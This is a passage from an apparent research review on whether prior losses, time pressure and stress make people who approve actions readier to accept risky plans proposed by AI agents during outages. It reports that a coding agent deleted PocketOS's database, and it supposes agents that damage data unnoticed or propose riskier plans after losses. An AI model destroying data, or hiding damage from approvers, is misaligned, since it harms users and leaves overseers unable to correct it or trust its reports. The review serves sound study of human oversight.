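|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 85.5 seconds | 78.3 seconds | 7.2 seconds | 0.02 |
| An algorithm | 99.1 seconds | 98.1 seconds | 1.0 second | 0.61 |
| The student | 82.7 seconds | 85.3 seconds | −2.6 seconds | 0.59 |
| A humanoid robot | 83.5 seconds | 74.0 seconds | 9.5 seconds | 0.01 |

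Székely and Michael found that students played for longer after a person had apparently worked hard, but an algorithm's work made almost no difference. The students had waited just as long for the algorithm, so waiting alone doesn't explain the difference. Their own effort had no clear effect either, so Székely and Michael concluded that the students felt committed to their partner and were not responding to sunk costs. This evidence suggests that an approver would feel less committed by an AI agent's earlier work than by a colleague's.

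This evidence is weak, however. An effect that is significant with a human partner but not with an algorithm doesn't establish that the two effects differ. Comparing them directly, using the published averages and test results, gives a p-value of about 0.1. A reliable test would need three or four times as many people in each group, even if the true difference is as large as the one observed. The game also had no failing plan to rescue, and students who stayed too long suffered only a little boredom.

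The robot result suggests that people can feel committed to a machine if it seems enough like a person. In *A Humanoid Robot's Effortful Adaptation Boosts Partners' Commitment*, Vignolo, Powell and colleagues also found that people were more committed to teaching a robot that had made an effort to adapt to them. A coding agent is like the algorithm in having no body or face, but it can hold a conversation, apologise for a failed step and describe how hard it has worked. Székely and colleagues suggest that designers could use signs of effort to make people more patient with robots, but the same patience could lead an approver to keep a failing migration running.

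Experiments with human partners indicate that people respond to a partner's apparent effort as well as to good results. In *Effort and performance in a cooperative activity are boosted by perception of a partner's effort*, Chennells and Michael (2018) found that people worked harder and persisted longer when their partner seemed to have made more effort. In *The fruits of our labour*, people became more committed to partners who adapted to them, mainly when they believed the partner was willing to make an effort to adapt. An approver who thinks an agent's work is effortless may feel no such commitment, however many steps the agent has completed.

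People don't seem to have a settled view of whether machines care about their past work. Howard, Sehl and colleagues (2024), in *Sunk cost predictions as theory of mind*, asked participants which of two identical-looking rocks a character would keep if one had been easy to collect and the other hard. The character was an adult, a child, an animal or a robot. The 90 people in the first experiment expected a robot to favour the rock that had been hard to get, but the 220 in the second did not. People who thought an agent could recognise waste were more likely to expect it to keep that rock. These were predictions about a robot's choices, so they don't show whether a person would feel obliged to continue a robot's work.

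An AI system will seldom be solely responsible for the earlier work. A colleague may have chosen the plan, written the agent's instructions and checked its first results, and the approver could feel obliged to that colleague. An approver who agreed to each earlier stage also has past decisions to justify, even if the agent did all the work. Both motives would remain even if people called the migration "the agent's plan".

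No published experiment seems to have varied whether a person or an AI system made the earlier investment in a failing plan. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025), a paper on escalation by language models, cites work by Weinrich (2025) on escalation when people and AI systems collaborate, which may come closer. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) studied the reverse case, in which AI search agents inherited a record of searches that had led to a dead end. Such records could make agents slower to change strategy, but describing the work as someone else's had no detectable effect on any model. This doesn't tell us how a human approver would respond to an AI system's work.

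An experiment on approvers could use the migration. All participants would see the same half-finished move, with the same remaining work, risk of failure and rollback time. They would read that the first half had taken either 10 or 90 hours, and that either a colleague or an AI agent had done it at the same hourly cost. They would also see an independent estimate of the remaining time, so that they wouldn't take a slow start as a sign that the rest would be slow. If people dislike waste, the extra 80 hours should make them more willing to continue, regardless of who did the work. If they feel obliged to another person, the extra hours should matter mainly when a colleague worked them. As a further check, the experiment could let another team reuse the scripts, so that stopping the migration would not waste the work. Any remaining effect of the colleague's hours should then come from something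 other than waste.

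## What changes under the pressure of a live incident?

An approver in an outage usually has less time than the gamblers and investors in these experiments, is probably under stress, works in a team and has professional training. Any of these differences could change how a loss affects the approver's choice. Most studies of time pressure and stress test how people choose between lotteries that lose money. Few make people lose first, so the effect of pressure after a loss has to be inferred.

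### Time pressure

In *Tempus Fugit*, Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann (2011) gave 176 students in Amsterdam a series of choices between lotteries. About half had four seconds for each choice. The rest had a minute but typically took about six seconds. Anyone who answered too late risked receiving the worst possible result from either lottery.

In some choices, students could take a sure loss or a gamble with the same average loss, such as losing €10 for certain or taking an even chance of losing €20 or nothing. Students without time pressure chose the sure loss 47% of the time, while those under time pressure chose it 60% of the time. Time pressure made no difference to choices between gains.

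Other choices offered a chance to finish ahead. In one, students could take a 60% chance of losing €5 and a 40% chance of losing €14, or a 20% chance of winning €4 and an 80% chance of losing €14. The second option is worse by €1.80 on average. Time pressure made students about 25 percentage points more likely to choose gambles like the second. Kocher and colleagues suggest that hurried people focus on their overall chance of reaching a result they particularly want (an "aspiration level"), which here would be breaking even. Showing students the expected value of each option made them about 12 percentage points less likely to choose these gambles, whether or not they were hurried.

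Time pressure made finishing ahead of zero more appealing to the students, but made just getting back to zero less appealing. The break-even effect doesn't explain this pattern, because the gambles in the first set could also end with no loss, and hurried students chose them less often.

At the company that has lost ten hours of data, an approver who counts from before the incident sees the restore as a sure loss and the repair as a gamble that can at best break even. An approver who counts from the present sees the restore as a sure gain and the repair as a gamble that might lose. Hurried students became more cautious in both kinds of choice. When they chose between an option that always gained and a gamble that might lose, they avoided the gamble 17 points more often, although it was better on average. If approvers respond like these students, time pressure should make them more likely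 to choose the restore. The exception would be when they have a target that the repair could beat and the restore would miss.

The published version, *Tempus fugit* (2013), adds a second experiment and reports the same pattern. Larger experiments found the opposite for losses. In *The effect of fast and slow decisions on risk taking* (2017), Kirchler, Andersson and colleagues tested about 1,700 people in Sweden, the United States and Austria, compared with 271 in the two earlier experiments. Participants chose between a sure loss and an even chance of losing a larger amount or nothing. Some had to answer within seven seconds, while others had to wait seven or 20 seconds before answering. The hurried groups gambled 53.3% of the time, compared with 45.6% for the delayed groups. The difference was significant in all four experiments.

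Only the last experiment included a group who could answer whenever they liked. They gambled on losses 45% of the time, the same as the hurried group, while those who had to wait gambled 40% of the time. So waiting seems to have reduced risk taking, and there is no sign that hurrying increased it. Kirchler and colleagues point out that Kocher's four-second limit could have caused more mistakes, which are hard to distinguish from a change in attitude to risk.

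Another experiment, reported in *Investigating the origin and consequences of endogenous default options*, did find that time pressure itself makes people take more risks when facing losses. Under time pressure, people relied more on a default, which was the safe option for gains and the risky option for losses. The paper also reviews earlier work and finds no consensus on the effect of time pressure.

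The time limits in these experiments are all a matter of seconds, barely enough to read the options. An approver in an outage may have five minutes, which is enough to compare two averages but perhaps not to check whether a backup works. The experiments don't test how people decide when they have time to think but not to gather more information.

### Acute stress

Porcelli and Delgado (2009) tested whether stress changes attitudes to risk. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *From Stress to Financial Mess*, volunteers held a hand in ice-cold water to induce stress, or in water at room temperature, and then chose between two gambles, one with a larger but less likely payout and the other with a smaller but more likely one. This is closer to a real recovery decision than a choice involving a sure result.

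Porcelli and Delgado found that stress strengthened the reflection effect, the tendency to be cautious with gains and take more risk with losses. They argued that stress disrupts deliberate thinking, so people fall back on automatic reactions to risk. If the same happens in an outage, stress would make a risky repair more attractive to an approver who compares outcomes with the state before the incident, and less attractive to one who compares them with the current state.

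Starcke and Brand (2016) later combined 32 laboratory studies of stress and decisions under uncertainty and found that stressed people took more risk on average. However, that average covers many kinds of task. In some, people had to learn which choices were better, which is a poor match for judging a plan with stated odds. The effect did not differ significantly by age, sex or time since the stress.

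Later experiments with larger samples have mostly failed to find an effect of stress on risk-taking. Sokol-Hessner, Raio and colleagues (2016), in *Acute stress does not affect risky monetary decision-making*, tested 120 people on two days, using either ice-cold water to cause stress or lukewarm water as a control each day. Stress raised the hormone cortisol but did not change people's attitudes to risk, how heavily they weighed losses, or how consistently they chose. They weighed losses 2.22 times as heavily as gains without stress and 2.19 times with it. But the task included no choices between two losses, where Porcelli and Delgado had found that people took more risk under stress.

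*Stress and risk* (Parslow and Rose, 2022) used a stressor more like an incident call. Participants gave a speech in a mock job interview and did mental arithmetic in front of others. Among 194 people, stress had no overall effect on risk attitudes. The study had a good chance of detecting a medium-sized effect but could have missed a small one.

Parslow and Rose also list 16 earlier experiments with similar methods. Five found no significant effect, five found more risk taking in at least some participants, and three found less. The other three found both, depending on the participants' sex, the size of the risk or the time since the stress. Small samples and mistakes may each explain some of the disagreement. Stressed people who choose carelessly can look more or less cautious than they are, and only two of the 16 studies accounted for this.

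The few experiments that separate losses from gains disagree too. In *Stress effects on framed decisions* (2013), Pabst, Brand and Wolf compared how stressed and unstressed people handled gains and losses in a dice game. Stress made people more cautious about losses, the reverse of what Porcelli and Delgado found, and had no effect on gains. In *Prolonged Effects of Acute Stress on Decision-Making under Risk* (Yamakawa, Ohira and colleagues, 2016), 14 people stressed two hours earlier took fewer risks with gains than 12 unstressed people did, but not with losses.

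This evidence doesn't support a general rule that stress makes approvers reckless after a loss, but stress may still worsen their choices in other ways. A meta-analysis, *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (2016), found that stress impairs working memory and cognitive flexibility, the ability to adjust one's thinking when a task changes. An approver needs working memory to keep several possible results in mind, and cognitive flexibility to notice when a diagnosis no longer fits.

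### Teams and the pull of familiar actions

Approvers rarely work through an incident alone, and a threat may affect the whole team. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) proposed in *Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* that individuals, groups and organisations become less flexible under threat. They take in less information, concentrate control among fewer people and fall back on well-learned actions. This can help when the threat is familiar, because the usual response is probably right, but it does harm when the situation is new.

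If an AI system proposes an unfamiliar repair that could recover all the lost data, the break-even effect predicts that the loss will make the team more willing to approve it. But threat rigidity predicts that the team will refuse the repair and do what it usually does.

However, threat rigidity depends on whether the team knows the action, while the break-even effect depends on whether the action could cancel the loss. If a team always restarts the database, a restart is familiar but can still be very risky because it might corrupt the remaining records, and both theories could predict approval. When an AI system proposes an unfamiliar repair that could recover only part of the data and might cause further damage, both could predict refusal.

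| Proposed action | Threat rigidity predicts | Break-even effect predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, could recover everything | Approval | Approval |
| Familiar, partial recovery only | Approval | Refusal if it carries risk |
| Unfamiliar, could recover everything | Refusal | Approval |
| Unfamiliar, partial recovery only | Refusal | Refusal if it carries risk |

The evidence for threat rigidity in groups is mixed. Gladstein and Reilly (1985), in *Group Decision Making under Threat*, studied teams of management students running simulated companies. Under threat, the teams used less information, as the theory predicts, but did not concentrate control in fewer hands.

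Driskell and Salas (1991), in *Group Decision Making under Stress*, found that people in a leading role became more receptive to a partner's judgement under stress, the opposite of what would be expected if stress made leaders rigid. An approver under stress might therefore give more weight to someone else's proposal. But the partner was presented as another person and the task was not a recovery, so the result is only weak evidence of whether the same approver would accept an unfamiliar script from an AI agent.

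The evidence for the break-even effect comes from individuals choosing bets. The closest support under pressure comes from Kocher and colleagues, who found that hurried students favoured poor gambles that could put them ahead. Those gambles were no less familiar than the alternatives, so the students had no habit to fall back on. Neither theory has a clear advantage here. One team could show both effects if it searched too narrowly for a fix and then chose the familiar fix most likely to undo the whole loss.

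### Pressing on with an approach

Unlike gamblers in a laboratory, pilots work in trained teams under stress and time pressure. A crew makes a plan-continuation error when it keeps to its original plan despite signs that the plan should change. Typically, a crew approaching an airport expects to land before a storm arrives, and continues as the wind strengthens when it should climb away and try again.

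*Errors in Aviation Decision Making* (Orasanu, Martin and Davison, 1998) examined decisions that the US National Transportation Safety Board had judged to be mistakes in its review of 37 airline accidents between 1978 and 1990. About three-quarters were plan-continuation errors. The sample includes only accidents and leaves out crews who pressed on and landed safely, so it can't show how often pilots press on in bad conditions. Investigators who know that a flight crashed may also see warning signs more clearly than the crew could.

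Orasanu and colleagues attributed the errors mainly to unclear, changing conditions and conflicting goals. Each report of wind or visibility may differ only slightly from the last, so no single report seems to require a new plan. Crews may also want to arrive on time and underestimate the risk. In this explanation, crews continue because they misjudge the situation, whereas in the sunk-cost explanation they continue because of the time and fuel they have already used.

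Wiegmann, Goh and O'Hare (2002), in *The Role of Situation Assessment and Flight Experience*, had pilots in a flight simulator meet worsening weather either early or late in a flight. Those who met it early flew on longer before turning away, and they were also more optimistic about the weather. More experienced pilots turned away sooner. These results favour misjudgement over sunk cost as the explanation, since sunk cost should have made the pilots who met the weather late press on further.

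Records of real flights are less clear. *General Aviation Pilot Behaviours in the Face of Adverse Weather* (Batt and O'Hare, 2005) examined 491 Australian reports of encounters with bad weather. Pilots navigating by sight were most likely to fly into cloud in the last fifth of their planned route. Sunk cost or the completion effect could explain this, but a pilot near the destination may also reasonably think that landing is safer than turning back.

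Loss framing seems to affect pilots as well. O'Hare and Smitheram (1995), in *"Pressing On" into Deteriorating Conditions*, asked pilots whether they would continue a flight into worsening weather. Pilots who considered the decision in terms of gains were less likely to continue than those who considered it in terms of losses. Flight training therefore does not seem to remove the effect of framing, though the pilots' experience in the simulator may have helped them judge the weather.

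None of these studies imposed a loss on professionals and then measured how risky their next choice was, and none involved on-call engineers, security responders or incident commanders. Approvers can learn most from the aviation evidence about gradual change. If a migration's error rate rises from 1% to 2%, then 3%, each increase may look too small to justify stopping, even though the approver would have rejected a migration that started at 3%. This could happen in the first hour, before the team has much work to lose.

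### One outage from first alarm to closure

The outage in this example is invented, and the predictions about the approver are inferences from the gambling and pressure experiments. An online booking service aims to be available 99.9% of the time, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. Earlier faults have used 13 minutes, leaving 30. There is no penalty for missing the target.

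| Time | What happens | Missing bookings | Downtime target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | First alarm: the service stops, and the last hour of bookings is damaged | Loss open | 30 minutes left |
| 14:12 | A rollback prevents further damage, but the service stays down | Loss open | 18 minutes left; only a risky fix can meet the target |
| 14:30 | Engineers are still starting a standby copy | Loss open | Can no longer be met |
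| 14:37 | The service returns without the damaged bookings | Loss open; a repair might recover them all | Missed by seven minutes |
| 17:00 | Engineers find that the log needed for the repair has been overwritten | Can no longer be recovered | No change |
| Next day | The company tells its customers and closes the incident | Loss settled | No change |

At 14:12, the approver has two options. Starting the standby copy will certainly take 25 minutes and miss the target by seven. A repair script proposed by an AI system has a 60% chance of restoring service in 10 minutes, eight minutes before the target, and a 40% chance of taking an hour. The script's expected time is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 60 = 30 minutes, so the standby copy is the better choice.

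The target could act as a break-even point, because only the script can meet it. But Tversky and Kahneman's value function doesn't predict that the approver will take the gamble. If the approver measures gains and losses from the target, the script would need a 72% chance of success, slightly more than the 70% that would justify it on expected downtime alone, because a failed repair would miss the target by 42 minutes. The target makes the script more attractive only if meeting it has some extra value, as Kocher and colleagues' explanation assumes. The students in their study who had to decide quickly often chose this kind of gamble, which offered a chance to finish ahead when the alternatives could only lose.

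By 14:30, no action can meet the target, so this attraction should disappear. Thaler and Johnson's participants became more cautious when they could not break even, and an approver might too. But the attraction would return if the approver adopted a new target, such as keeping the outage under an hour.

The service is running again from 14:37, so customers are no longer waiting, but the missing bookings may still be recoverable. Suppose the AI system now proposes a script that could rebuild all of them or damage the new ones. The loss is not yet final and the script could reverse all of it, so the break-even effect should be strong even though the time pressure has eased. A researcher who recorded only the decisions made while the service was down would miss this effect.

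Once the log is gone, the loss can't be recovered, but the approver may still see it as open. An approver who hasn't heard about the log might approve a repair that cannot work and could damage the new bookings. A loss that people have accepted can also become open again, as when PocketOS recovered data that had seemed permanently lost. Closing the incident the next day may settle the loss and make the approver more cautious, in line with the realisation effect. However, closing a ticket moves no money, and closing losses only on a screen did not always change how gamblers bet.

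## Do losses make people readier to accept an AI's proposal?

Answering this question would take an experiment in which participants have already suffered a loss, an AI system makes the proposals, and the proposals differ in variance. A brief search found no experiment with all three features, though one may exist. The proposals need to differ in variance because, if they all carried the same risk, people might approve more of them after a loss because they trusted the AI or wanted to be finished, rather than because they had become more willing to take risks.

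### The nearest experiment

Bagnari de Seabra (2024), in *AI and Decision-Making Under Risk*, a master's dissertation, came closest. In this online study, 138 people played two rounds of a card game. Each player saw 64 face-down cards and decided how many to turn over. Every card added 20 cents, but one hidden card wiped out the round's earnings. A player who turns over k cards avoids the hidden card with probability (64 − k)/64, so the expected value in euros is:

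EV = 0.2 × k × (64 − k)/64

This is highest at 32 cards. About half the players had to consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o before choosing. The chatbot was instructed to ask how much risk they liked and then give rational advice.

| Group | Average cards, first round | Average cards, second round |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 26.2 | 23.4 |
| Chatbot | 28.0 | 28.4 |

The five-card difference in the second round was statistically significant (p = 0.04). Players without the chatbot who had earned nothing in the first round became more cautious in the second, but players with the chatbot did not.

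The chatbot therefore seems to have removed the caution that follows a bad result. But in this game the extra risk was worth taking. Turning over 23 cards earns €2.95 on average, and turning over 28 earns €3.15. In the second round, about a quarter of the chatbot group chose exactly 32 cards, compared with fewer than one in twenty of the others. The chatbot may simply have steered people to 32, which is the best number, and one unlucky draw is no reason to change it.

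The experiment was also a poor model of an incident. Players who had a bad first round lost only what they had hoped to earn in it, and the chatbot did not offer them a safe plan and a risky one to accept or refuse. The analysis left out anyone who turned over more than 52 cards, so the boldest players are missing. Only 145 of the 301 people who started the study finished it, and the chatbot version took much longer, so the people who finished each version may have differed.

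Bagnari de Seabra suggests that people take more risk when an AI system seems to share the responsibility. The test of this idea relied on a short questionnaire about how much control people feel they have over their lives, and the questionnaire had very poor reliability. Among chatbot users, those with a more favourable attitude to AI turned over more cards, but they may have differed from the others in many other ways.

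### Threatened losses and delegation to AI

People sometimes prefer human judgement to a machine's even when the machine performs better, which researchers call algorithm aversion. If losses weakened this preference, approvers might accept an AI system's plan more readily during an incident. Several studies have tested a related idea by varying whether people could earn or lose money on a task.

In *Humans' Use of AI Assistance*, Bockstedt and Buckman (2025) let participants delegate a decision to a human assistant or an AI assistant. When good performance earned money, participants strongly preferred the human, even after the AI had done better at the task. When poor performance cost them part of a sum they already held, they delegated to the human and the AI at similar rates. The pattern held across different levels of task complexity and different amounts of money. Bockstedt and Buckman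 argue that a possible loss makes people more aware of the situation. If that awareness draws attention to each assistant's record, a possible loss should make people readier to delegate to an AI only when its record is good.

Bizer, Filiz and colleagues (2024), in *Casting out the devil with Beelzebub?*, expected a similar result and found the opposite. They had 200 students in Germany complete 50 rounds of a tedious coding task. Half received a €5 note for it and then faced an investment that could cost them €3. The other half earned €2 and could gain €3. Each student chose whether an algorithm or a human expert would make the investment decision. Students in both groups knew that they had a 70% chance of finishing with €5 if they chose the algorithm and a 60% chance if they chose the expert. Otherwise they would finish with €2.

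Of the students who could lose money, 23% chose the expert over the algorithm, compared with 9% of those who could gain money (p = 0.007). A taste for risk can't explain this choice, because both advisers offered the same two results and the algorithm made the better one more likely. The students who chose the expert must have cared about who decided, or made a mistake. Bizer and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Filiz and colleagues in which algorithm aversion became more common as the possible consequences became more serious.

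The two studies found opposite effects, but their participants also had different initial preferences. Bockstedt and Buckman's participants preferred the human when they could gain, while 91% of Bizer and colleagues' students already chose the algorithm, so a threatened loss could hardly make it more popular. In both studies, the threat weakened people's initial preference. That could happen if people choose less consistently when they might lose money, though neither study set out to test this.

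Other results don't fit that pattern. In three studies reported in *Rise of the machines*, Candrian and Scherer (2022) found that people preferred delegating to AI rather than to humans, especially when a decision could bring losses. Bizer and colleagues describe an experiment by Lin and colleagues (2023) in which the difference between gains and losses affected people's trust in human recommendations but not in a computer's. Even with money at stake, lenders in *Delegation to Humans and Algorithms in Financial Decision Making* (2026) were more willing to delegate to an algorithm than to a person, although borrowers then repaid less.

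These delegation experiments all concern losses that people might suffer, whereas an approver in an incident has already suffered one. The break-even effect can't arise in the experiments, because a student holding a €5 note has no earlier loss to win back and can at best keep the money. The nearest equivalent in operations is a decision made before anything has gone wrong, such as whether to let an AI agent carry out a delicate upgrade.

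In the example of the missing data, a failed repair would destroy two more hours of data, and an approver may fear that loss as the students feared losing €3. So we may learn something from the studies of threatened losses about an approver's fear of making things worse, but not about the hope of getting everything back.

Jenkin, Kelley and colleagues propose that people are less likely to follow an AI system's advice on operational decisions if they see the advice as an unusual loss. Approving the restore means giving up five hours of data for certain. If this idea holds for incidents, approvers might reject an AI system's sound advice to restore because it means accepting a loss, even if they have no special liking for risky repairs.

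Time pressure and difficulty may matter more than the loss. Bizer and colleagues cite Jung and Seiter (2021), who found that time pressure reduced algorithm aversion, and Bogert and colleagues (2021), who found that people relied more on algorithms as a task became harder. Outages usually involve both time pressure and difficulty, so a company whose engineers approved more AI proposals during outages could not conclude that losses were the cause.

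### Does AI advice change the risk people take?

A loss can lead to a riskier approval only if the content of the proposal influences the approver's choice. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured this influence among 400 employees in South Korea. Each employee divided an imaginary pension balance among eleven investment products, with a bonus that depended on performance. They then saw a portfolio recommended by an AI system and could revise their own. Half, chosen at random, saw an aggressive portfolio from GPT-4 Turbo, and the other half saw a more cautious one from GPT-4o. Participants did not know which model had produced the advice.

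After seeing the recommendation, 81% of people revised their portfolios. Of those, 95% moved towards the recommendation, typically by about half the suggested amount. Choi and colleagues placed every portfolio on a scale from zero (the cautious recommendation) to one (the aggressive recommendation). The two groups finished 0.37 apart, so their final choices differed by about 37% as much as the advice did.

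People who saw the aggressive advice ended up with higher expected returns and more risk, with no detectable change in the return per unit of risk. A short explanation of the reasoning behind the portfolio made no detectable difference. The experiment is good evidence that an AI system's proposal can change how much risk a person accepts, but nobody in it had lost anything first.

Like the adjustable bets in the gambling experiments, these partial changes don't show how often people would approve a whole plan. The pension result would apply more directly if the approver could first test the repair on a tenth of the records.

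In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) tested whether a human's involvement makes AI advice more persuasive. They worked with a large German savings bank that was considering offering investments in personal loans. A machine-learning model produced advice, which bankers reviewed, and the bankers had the final say. Customers visiting a branch received money to invest and made their own initial choices. They then received advice from the AI alone, advice from a banker working with the AI, or the same joint advice presented as a banker's.

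Customers followed joint advice from a banker and an AI more closely than advice from the AI alone, especially for riskier investments. They followed the advice about as closely when they believed the banker had worked alone, so they don't seem to have thought the combination produced better advice. A further online experiment suggested that a human's involvement made the advice feel more trustworthy. The customers who relied on the joint advice earned more because it was good.

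An approver might similarly accept an AI agent's risky repair plan more readily if an engineer forwards it with a note of support than if it comes straight from the agent, even if the engineer has barely read it. This is an inference from investments made in a calm setting by the bank's customers, who had not lost money beforehand.

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant who acted only as an adviser, and some with nobody. The final sample of 572 included these advisers. People preferred the AI's advice to a human's, but neither changed the amount they gave. They may already have known how generous they wanted to be, whereas few people know how to divide a pension among eleven products. An approver reading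 an unfamiliar repair script is probably more like the pension investors.

An approver can also put off a decision and ask for more evidence. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people were much less likely to withhold judgement when they had AI advice, even if the advice was wrong. Paying them for accuracy made them somewhat more willing to withhold judgement, though still less willing than without AI, and more likely to override the advice. High stakes may thus encourage approvers to question a proposal, but a past loss is different from a payment that depends on the next answer.

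The wording of a proposal may also affect whether people accept it. In *The impact of phrasing on advice-taking under gain and loss frames*, Chang gave students repeated choices between two cards, with advice that was right 60% of the time. Warnings seemed to influence students more when wrong choices cost money, and promises seemed to influence them more when right choices earned it. This pattern appeared in a statistical model of how the students learned, but not consistently in their choices, and the adviser was not presented as an AI. It is too early to expect an agent's warning that "the restore will lose five hours" to have much effect on approvals.

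Few studies compare how much risk people take on an AI's advice with how much they take on a person's. Bagnari de Seabra's dissertation describes a trading experiment by Folomeeva and colleagues (2022) in which people risked more on an AI's recommendations than on an expert trader's, but only when they agreed with the recommendation. It also describes a study by Cui (2022) in which making an AI adviser more human-like led people to take less financial risk. An AI adviser's effect may therefore depend on how it is presented as well as on what it recommends.

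### When the AI caused the loss

The founder of PocketOS says that a coding agent deleted the company's database. A company in that position has to decide whether to let the same agent attempt the repair. Approvers might be drawn to the agent's plan because it could undo the loss, or distrust it because the agent caused the loss.

Older research suggests that distrust would make people less ready to accept an AI's proposal after a loss. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey gave the name "algorithm aversion" to their finding that people used a superior algorithm less once they had seen it make mistakes. People also forgave an algorithm's errors less readily than a human's. In 2018, the same researchers found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Approvers who can edit an agent's plan might likewise keep using the agent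 after it makes a mistake.

More recent results are less clear about whether people punish machines more than human advisers. In *AI Advisor or Human Expert?*, Stachowicz and Idzikowska asked 212 people to imagine buying airline tickets, buying a winter jacket and investing in shares. Every story ended badly, either because the buyer had followed wrong advice or because they had rejected correct advice. The adviser was either an algorithm or a human expert. Participants then rated from 1 to 5 how willing they would be to take advice from the same source again.

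| What happened | Algorithm | Human expert | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | 1.86 | 2.04 | 0.19 |
| Rejected right advice | 3.56 | 3.95 | 0.007 |

After following wrong advice, people were reluctant to use either the human expert or the algorithm again, and the small difference in reluctance was not significant. They preferred the human expert overall, including when the advice had been right. This suggests a general preference for human advice, with no clear sign of an extra penalty for an algorithm's mistake. The study can't separate the effect of following advice from the effect of its being wrong, because the advice people followed was always wrong. The losses were also imaginary, and someone who has just lost a real database may react more strongly.

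Approvers can only penalise mistakes they know about. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. Some AI assistants always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. In some versions, participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

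With this feedback, participants came to follow the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without it, they followed the unreliable assistant 48% of the time and the reliable one 38%. They tended to rely heavily on the assistant from the start and cut back only when they saw that it was wrong. In a comparison that included feedback, participants followed AI advisers more often than human ones (83% against 65%).

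After a repair, an approver usually learns within minutes whether the service has returned, but might not notice a few hundred corrupted records for weeks. An agent that restores the service but damages the data could therefore keep the approver's trust. Even a large loss may not reduce reliance on the agent if nobody has worked out that the agent caused it. However, Jones and colleagues' participants were answering quiz questions, and an engineer with access to logs may be better at finding mistakes.

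Findings also conflict on whether people can share the blame with an AI system whose advice they follow. Bagnari de Seabra cites Beretta and colleagues (2019), who found that people felt less responsible after following a wrong suggestion from an intelligent machine than after following one from a human. Stachowicz and Idzikowska cite Aschauer and colleagues (2023), who suggest that managers may be more inclined to share responsibility with a human adviser. Approvers who expect to share the blame with an AI agent have less to fear from a risky repair that fails, but an AI proposal should make those who expect to bear it alone more careful, particularly after the agent has already failed once.

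### The argument from loss to approval

The claim that losses make people readier to approve an AI system's risky plan depends on several steps, some of which researchers have tested, mostly outside operational settings.

| Link in the argument | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The approver treats the loss as still open and counts from the state before it | Tested only in part | Gambling experiments changed whether losses were open; none measured an approver's reference point |
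| An open loss makes a gamble that could cancel it more attractive | Tested, with mixed results | Gambling and investment experiments |
| The attraction also applies to accepting or refusing someone else's plan | Untested | None found |
| The loss does not make the approver distrust the AI system | Tested only in part | Bockstedt and Buckman, Bizer and colleagues and Candrian and Scherer on threatened losses; Stachowicz and Idzikowska on wrong advice |
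| A riskier proposal from an AI system leads people to take more risk | Tested for pension portfolios | Choi and colleagues |
| After a loss, AI advice makes people take more risk than they would alone | Tested only in part | Bagnari de Seabra, after missed earnings |
| The approver accepts a risky plan whose expected value is worse than the alternative's | Untested with AI proposals after a loss | None found |

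The third link matters because nearly all the evidence for the break-even effect comes from people choosing their own bets. Someone who has to think of a gamble, find the money and place the bet has several chances to reconsider. An approver only has to click a button, which might make a tempting gamble easier to accept. But a written proposal can list the risks, and an approver who sees the job as checking other people's plans may look harder for faults.

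The fourth link could reverse the argument. If a serious loss makes people warier of algorithms, as Bizer and colleagues' results suggest, approvers may refuse a good repair from an AI system that they would have accepted from a colleague. A loss seems most likely to help get a risky AI proposal approved if a disk failure caused it, the data may still be recoverable, and the agent has a good record. It seems least likely to help if the agent deleted the data itself and everyone knows. These are inferences, since no experiment has compared the two cases.

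An experiment could test the main untested links together. One group of participants would first lose ten hours of paid work to a fault, while another group would lose nothing. Everyone would then choose between two changes. One certainly saves five hours. The other has a 7/12 chance of saving ten hours and a 5/12 chance of losing two, so it also saves five on average. Half the participants would be offered the risky change and half the safe one, and anyone who refused would get the other change. The proposal would come from either an AI system or a colleague.

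| What the loss does | Acceptance of the risky proposal | Acceptance of the safe proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Makes people readier to agree to anything | Rises | Rises |
| Makes a chance to break even more attractive | Rises | Falls |
| Makes people distrust the proposer | Falls | Falls |

Comparing the AI system with the colleague would show whether any of these changes is specific to AI. If about half of people accept the risky proposal, the experiment would need nearly 800 people in each of four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-percentage-point difference between the loss's effect on acceptance of the AI's proposals and its effect on acceptance of a colleague's. Bagnari de Seabra's study had 138 participants in total. Because both proposed changes have the same expected value, the experiment would also need a version with a slightly worse risky change, to test whether approvers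 would accept a lower expected value for the chance to get back to zero.

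## Do AI systems propose riskier plans after losses?

In the examples so far, the AI system has proposed the same plan whatever happened beforehand. But an AI agent also reads about the loss and may respond to it. If agents propose riskier plans after a loss, approvers will see those plans when they may be most willing to accept them.

The effects of a loss on the agent's proposals and on the approver's decisions would multiply. Suppose an agent ordinarily proposes a high-variance action in 10% of cases and the approver accepts half of those proposals, so 5% of cases end in a high-variance action. If a loss raises only the approver's acceptance rate, to 60%, that share rises to 6%. If the loss also leads the agent to propose high-variance actions in 30% of cases, the share rises to 18%. An agent that became more cautious after a loss could instead offset the approver's bias. If it proposed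 high-variance actions in 5% of cases, only 3% of cases would end in one, less than the original 5%.

These figures are invented. The experiments on language models, the AI systems behind such agents, mostly use the investment and gambling tasks that psychologists have given to people.

### Staw's task with a language model

Barkett and colleagues gave Staw's two-division task to o4-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. They ran 6,500 trials in four studies. In the first study, the model played the executive who divides the second sum, $20 million, between the two divisions. In half the trials, a predecessor had made the first choice. The table shows how much of the $20 million went to the division that had received the first investment.

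| Who chose the division | Average after good results | Average after bad results |
|---|---|---|
| The model | $14.41 million | $4.65 million |
| A predecessor | $14.19 million | $5.18 million |

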